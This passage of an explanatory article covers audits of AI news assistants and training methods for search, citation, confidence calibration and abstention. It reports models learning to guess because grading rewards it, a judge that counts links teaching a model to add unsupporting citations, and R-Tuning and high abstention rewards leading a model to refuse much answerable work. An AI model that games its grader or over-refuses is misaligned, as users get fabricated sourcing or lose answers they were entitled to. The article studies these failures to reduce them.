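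To include developing stories, the organisers would have to write some questions on the morning of the test. This is difficult with 22 newsrooms working in 14 languages. A smaller group could do it every week, and the full group could run a broader round once a year.

Each broadcaster should ask half its questions with the prefix and half without, chosen at random, so that the organisers can measure the prefix's effect directly. They could compare free and paid versions the same way. Broadcasters also have to decide whether to lift their blocks on AI crawlers. Lifting them shows how well an assistant handles an article it can read, while leaving them in place shows what users normally get.

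A second journalist, preferably from another organisation, should grade perhaps one answer in ten without seeing the first grade. The sample should include answers that the first journalist passed, so that the organisers can estimate how many serious errors that journalist missed. Some graders should come from outside the news industry. In the BBC's first report, Pete Archer, who runs its generative AI programme, suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular tests. This would also answer the complaint about broadcasters' interests.

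Software could do part of the grading. In the Stanford-led test, three AI judges nearly always agreed on whether a short answer matched the expected one. Another panel, which included some older models, had to identify what had gone wrong in each error and was unanimous on just over half of them. Even when AI judges agree, they may be wrong. It would be sensible to have software check dates, numbers, quotations and dead links, with spot checks, and have journalists assess context and opinion. That would save most of the time that made the 2025 audit slow, so the organisers could publish each result within weeks, with the model's name and the test date.

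## Training models to search, follow the evidence, cite it and admit doubt

Once an audit has shown which errors are common, a developer can try to train the model to avoid them, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example questions with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to write similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns whatever the grader rewards, even if the developer intended something else.

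Most published experiments use small open models and questions with settled answers. Very few test the trained models on news from after the training cutoff, so the gains may not carry over to an assistant answering questions about this morning's events.

### Teaching a model what year it is

A date in the system prompt helps only if the model uses it. In the test by van Adrichem and colleagues, a small OLMo 2 model was fine-tuned with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, and it learned to follow other years in that line too. It gave the right year 94.6% of the time and was off by less than half a year on average. A copy fine-tuned without the line was right 50.7% of the time and off by 6.8 years on average.

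Larger models may not need this training. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave the right year every time after ordinary fine-tuning.

The system prompt barely changes a model's verb tenses, but shifting the years in the fine-tuning data changed them more. For targets of 2017, 2029 and 2041, the year implied by the model's grammar came within three years of the target, but for 1988 it stayed at 2020. An assistant usually has to adjust by only a year or two, so this is more promising than the overall result suggests. But the researchers added the same amount to every number between 1000 and 9999, so a model trained this way also learns wrong dates for past events, and wrong prices and populations.

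None of these experiments included questions about the news. Even with the correct year, a model still has to account for the possibility that a minister named in its training data may have left office.

### Why not train on the latest news?

A developer could also keep training the model on new text, which can shift its verb tenses as well. OLMo 2 had two stages of pretraining, the second on a smaller, curated collection of text. After the second stage, the year implied by the smaller model's verb tenses had moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's from 2022 to 2024. Simple counts of years and tenses in the two collections shifted in the same direction, so the change in text probably caused the change in the models.

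The main drawback is forgetting. The same parameters hold old and new knowledge, so training on one subject can damage knowledge of another. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned a model on correct answers to factual questions, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 16%. It may have learned to answer briefly without working through the problems, rather than forgotten its arithmetic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw accuracy on unrelated subjects drop significantly after a warm-up on only 500 mathematics problems, and they suspect forgetting. Developers commonly mix older text into the new training data to limit the damage, which makes each update more expensive.

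Even without forgetting, the new knowledge would be patchy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts just after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 30% of the facts about local councillors appear once, the model should get at least about 30% of questions about them wrong. The rule assumes that the model can't work out the answers from a pattern and that its probabilities are well calibrated. It doesn't affect facts that the text repeats often, such as capital cities.

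Continued training could therefore teach a model who the pope is, but it would be unreliable for teaching the name of a village mayor whose election one newspaper reported. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced false answers at first and later increased them. No developer could retrain a model each time a death toll changed, so models still have to search.

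### Rewarding the model for a good search

Developers used to teach models to search by giving them instructions or examples to copy. According to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), Search-R1 and R1-Searcher were the first open systems to learn to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer. Closed systems such as OpenAI's o3 probably did so earlier.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and searching. Each search adds three passages to the text, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no separate reward for searching or for how it words a query, but it learned to search more often as training went on.

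The researchers left the retrieved passages out of the learning calculation, because the model hadn't written them and shouldn't learn to imitate them. Including them lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%. The table compares Search-R1 with other ways of using the same family of seven-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Average accuracy on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 18.1% |
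| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Retrieval without training | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

This is a large gain, but the model could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. The model dates from 2024, so its memory was often newer than its sources. For a training question about who is chancellor of Germany, with a reference answer from 2018, the model would have been rewarded for answering "Angela Merkel". Training like this teaches a model to look up facts missing from its memory, but gives it little practice in detecting when a remembered fact has changed.

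Exact matching is also a poor reward for news. If the reference answer is "1,000", "at least 1,000 as of Saturday" gets no reward, although it's the better answer. A model could learn to drop the words that make a changing figure accurate.

### The live web or a copy of it

Later systems brought the training closer to real searching. *DeepResearcher* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on the live web, where the system had to handle search limits, delays, pages that software couldn't read properly and sites that blocked crawlers. The trained model could check an answer against several sources and stay honest when it could not find an exact one.

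*LiteResearcher* (2026) treats the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to this kind of training. The same query can return different pages on different days, so a high reward may reflect luck in the search results more than good decisions by the model. *LiteResearcher* therefore trains its model in a simulated web with local search and browsing tools. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) uses a 2022 web snapshot for training and live search for testing.

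A snapshot makes training repeatable, but its contents never change. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, is closer to how news works. Its articles run from March 2025 to May 2026, and on each simulated day the model can find only those dated up to that day, so new articles appear as the date moves forward. A developer could use the same set-up to ask for an earthquake's death toll on one day and again on the next, and reward the model only if it searches again and updates its answer.

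Page dates would need care. AlphaBet takes them from a page's publication or modification data and falls back on the time of collection. If a page has its original publication date but the stored copy includes a later update, the model can read news from after that date and earn a reward for an answer it should not have been able to give.

Fresh questions are easier to produce than a changing web. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) instructs a model to draft several questions from a set of recent articles, check them against a list of requirements and keep the most challenging one that passes. The model must also judge whether each answer is likely to change within a year, within a few years or not at all. The instructions favour stable answers, which are easier to grade. As a result, the questions mostly test whether an assistant can find a new fact, and are a weaker test of whether it notices that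 an old fact is out of date.

### When to search again and when to stop

Rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't guarantee that it will keep searching. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to recognise when the evidence it has found is insufficient. By the end of training, the model issued more than six different queries on average, while models trained with two rival methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, issued fewer as training progressed. This addresses a real weakness, since most errors in the Stanford-led news test came from the search. However, the extra queries take more time and cost more money.

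*SAAS* (2026) deals with the opposite fault, needless searching. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search off and several times with it on. If enough of the attempts without search are correct, the method labels the question as not needing search. Otherwise, it labels the question as needing search. The method updates these labels as the model improves.

The labels reflect only whether the model's memory is right on the day of training, so they suit a question about someone's birthplace but not one about who currently holds a ministerial post. A developer using this method for news should label questions whose answers change as "search", even when the model's memory is still right.

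### Learning to follow the evidence

A model can run a good search and still answer from memory. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies why this happens, using 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models tested. Many concern the US drug regulator, finance, sport or people. For 223 of the facts, every model received the same ten search results and could open the pages, so the search engine could not explain differences between models. The study also records how often a model answered without opening any page.

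In some questions, the model must judge whether a statement is accurate. Each statement has two versions, one with the current value and one with the old value, which exposes a model that agrees with everything. Questions about facts that have not changed measure each model's baseline error rate. Without search, one model, Luna, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, so some changes could be guessed. Few training methods have been tested on a task this close to handling news.

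The usual training remedy is to fine-tune a model on examples where a document contradicts the model's memory. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in documents and showed that models ignored the change. They also added passages with swapped names to the training data, with the new name as the correct answer. Models trained this way relied less on memory and did 4–7% better on question sets that differed from the training data.

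If every example rewards the document, though, the model learns to believe any page, hoaxes included. A training set for news needs examples where the right response varies:

| What the model remembers | What the search finds | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Francis is pope | Several dated reports of Leo XIV's election | Name Leo XIV |
| X is the minister | A headline saying X is "expected to resign" | Name X and mention the report |
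| A politician's birthplace | One undated page with a different town | Search again, or say that the sources conflict |
| No information about a flood | An article about an earlier flood | Search again, or say that nothing relevant turned up |

Swapping names can't produce all of these, because an altered passage has no trustworthy date or source for the model to learn from. Real changes after the cutoff are better material. The developer has to keep some of them out of training for the final test and, as in an audit, replace them regularly.

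### Why models learn to guess

When even a good search leaves the answer in doubt, a model can guess or say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score even when *p* is 1%.

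OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* examined ten popular tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that only one gave even partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that guesses when unsure has an advantage. Search does not remove the problem, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails. OpenAI adds that accuracy can never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, such as who won an election when the votes are still being counted.

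Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),*

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose *t* is 0.75 and the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. A mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so guessing scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

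| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can take it into account, is newer. An assistant could use a low confidence threshold for a football score and a high one for a polling place. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be. A developer would have to set thresholds in the system prompt or train the model to infer them from the question. The scoring also has no category for "probably", which is often the best answer to a question about news.

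### What this looks like in commercial models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on four commercial models with 4,326 short factual questions. They added a check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they published with and without a one-point penalty.

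| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score under every penalty tested.

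Stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score with a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models became more cautious when told to, but not nearly enough. With penalties of three or nine points, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how developers can reduce errors by having a model abstain more often. On the same questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly but made far fewer errors because it often abstained. These were factual questions rather than news, and an assistant with search may behave differently. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots stopped refusing to answer once they could search.

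### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues put the confidence level into the reward itself. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *o* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*o − (q − o)².*

The first term pays for being right, and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score. Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

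| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% (inflated) | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 30% (understated) | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. That average is *p*², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty favors the likeliest answer. If the second term were the logarithmic score, another standard measure, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would get −0.07 on average. The model could get a higher reward, exactly 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

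The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model had to notice missing evidence. On the question set used for training, a right-or-wrong reward gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other question sets, the right-or-wrong reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 before training to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

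RLCR's confidence levels were also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the main question set, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training.

Damani and colleagues did not test RLCR on news from after the cutoff, where it has a built-in weakness. The model learns how reliable its memory was during training, but that memory becomes less reliable as the world changes. Suppose the model correctly learns to say "90%" when it names a minister. If 22% of ministers leave office within a year, as in the earlier example, only about 70% of those answers will still be right a year later. To correct for this, the developer would have to include old answers among the training examples or lower the model's confidence according to the age of its information.

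### Rewarding a model for saying it doesn't know

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, uses a simpler reward, in which a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. By the penalty rule, the model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

The method compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose three answers are wrong and one is "I don't know". A right-or-wrong grader gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With three possible rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer), abstaining scores above average, and the model learns to abstain. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25. Abstaining then scores below average, so the model becomes more willing to answer.

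Wei and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents to read.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

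TruthRL lowered accuracy by fewer than four points compared with the right-or-wrong reward and halved the wrong answers. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model declined 84.5% of the time, while some of the other methods were wrong nearly every time. Wrong answers also fell from 39.8% to 16.5% on questions that offer two possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which can lead a model to pick one.

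The gains carried over to three other question sets, but none consists of news from after the cutoff. A wrong answer rate of 19.4% would also be far too high for a news assistant. The experiment is better evidence that the reward works than of how well a large commercial model would perform with it.

### Rewarding citations that matter

A model that cites a page because the subject matches may still have taken the claim from memory. SelfCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a statement depends on the passage it cites. It removes the cited passage from the text and checks how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. It then keeps only the cited passage and checks whether the statement remains likely. Added together, the two checks reduce to

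*reward = log P(statement | cited passage only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited passage).*

Suppose the model would write "180,000 people left the city" with a probability of 0.40 when it has only the cited passage and 0.05 when it has everything except that passage. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 8, which is about 2.1. If the statement doesn't really depend on the cited passage, the probabilities might be 0.06 and 0.50, and the reward is −2.1. The method needs no human labels. The model proposes several citations for a statement, and further training teaches it to prefer the one with the highest reward. On a set of questions about long documents, SelfCite improved a combined measure of citation accuracy and completeness by up to 5.3 points out of 100.

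Those documents weren't breaking news, but news should suit the method better in one respect. The model can't know a fresh casualty figure from training, so removing the page that reports it should make the model much less likely to give that figure. For a well-known fact, such as the year Trump was first elected, removing the page hardly lowers the probability, so even a good citation gets little reward.

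If the search returns the same agency story on four sites and the model cites one, removing that page changes almost nothing, because the other three contain the same words. The software would have to group copies before calculating the reward. Even then, the reward would not show whether the page was satire or whether the outlet did its own reporting.

Other developers have a model grade the whole answer. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores a finished research report against a list of criteria and turns the scores into a reward. Such criteria can cover sourcing, context and wording, which exact matching ignores. But the judge can reward only what it checks, so if it counts links without opening them, the model will learn to add links whether or not they support its claims.

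### When one reward damages another

It is easy to make a model too cautious. Wei and colleagues tried three values for the abstention reward and left the other rewards unchanged. By the same reasoning as before, each value sets a different confidence threshold for answering.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
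| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from 0 to 0.5 raised the refusal rate by about ten points. Wrong answers fell by less than four points and right answers by six, so most of the extra refusals replaced answers that would have been correct. That might be acceptable for a question about where to vote, but it would annoy someone asking for last night's score.

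Fine-tuning can cause much worse damage. In R-Tuning, an earlier method, the developer finds questions that the model cannot answer and trains it to respond "I don't know". Wei and colleagues applied it to factual questions, counting a question as beyond the model if all 256 attempts were wrong. The model then declined 91% of school mathematics problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83% before the training. After TruthRL training instead, the model solved 84.6%.

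Searching and abstaining can also conflict. Suppose a developer uses a threshold of 75% and charges the model 0.05 points per search to save time. If a search has a 40% chance of finding the right report, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, searching earns

*0.4 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 3) − 0.05 = 0.27*

points on average, and the model learns to search. For an obscure local story, the chance of finding the report might be only 5%. The average is then −0.01, so the model earns more by declining at once. It would learn to give up on precisely the questions, such as those about Indian villages, where assistants already do badly. A developer can avoid this by making searches free until the model has tried a few different queries, including one in the local language.

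To detect effects like these, someone comparing two versions of a model has to count refusals and errors separately in each language. They also need the number of searches and the share of citations that are correct.

### What training cannot fix

Training cannot help a model find a report that its search engine has not indexed. A publisher may block the assistant's crawler, or the only report may be a radio bulletin. In the first minutes after an event, nobody may have written anything. If a suitable report is available for 85% of questions, even a perfectly trained model can give sourced answers to at most 85%. For the rest, training can at best teach the model to say "I found no report" instead of giving a wrong answer.

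The true share probably varies a lot between outlets. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the BBC is prominent and well indexed, so they tested search under favourable conditions and expect worse results for less prominent outlets. Companies with more permissive arrangements for crawling the BBC also had an advantage unrelated to how they trained their models.

These limits need different remedies. A licence can give the assistant access to a blocked site, and a search company can index more pages in Devanagari or return results suited to a user in India. If the figure in every available report is wrong, the assistant will repeat it until a journalist or an official corrects it.
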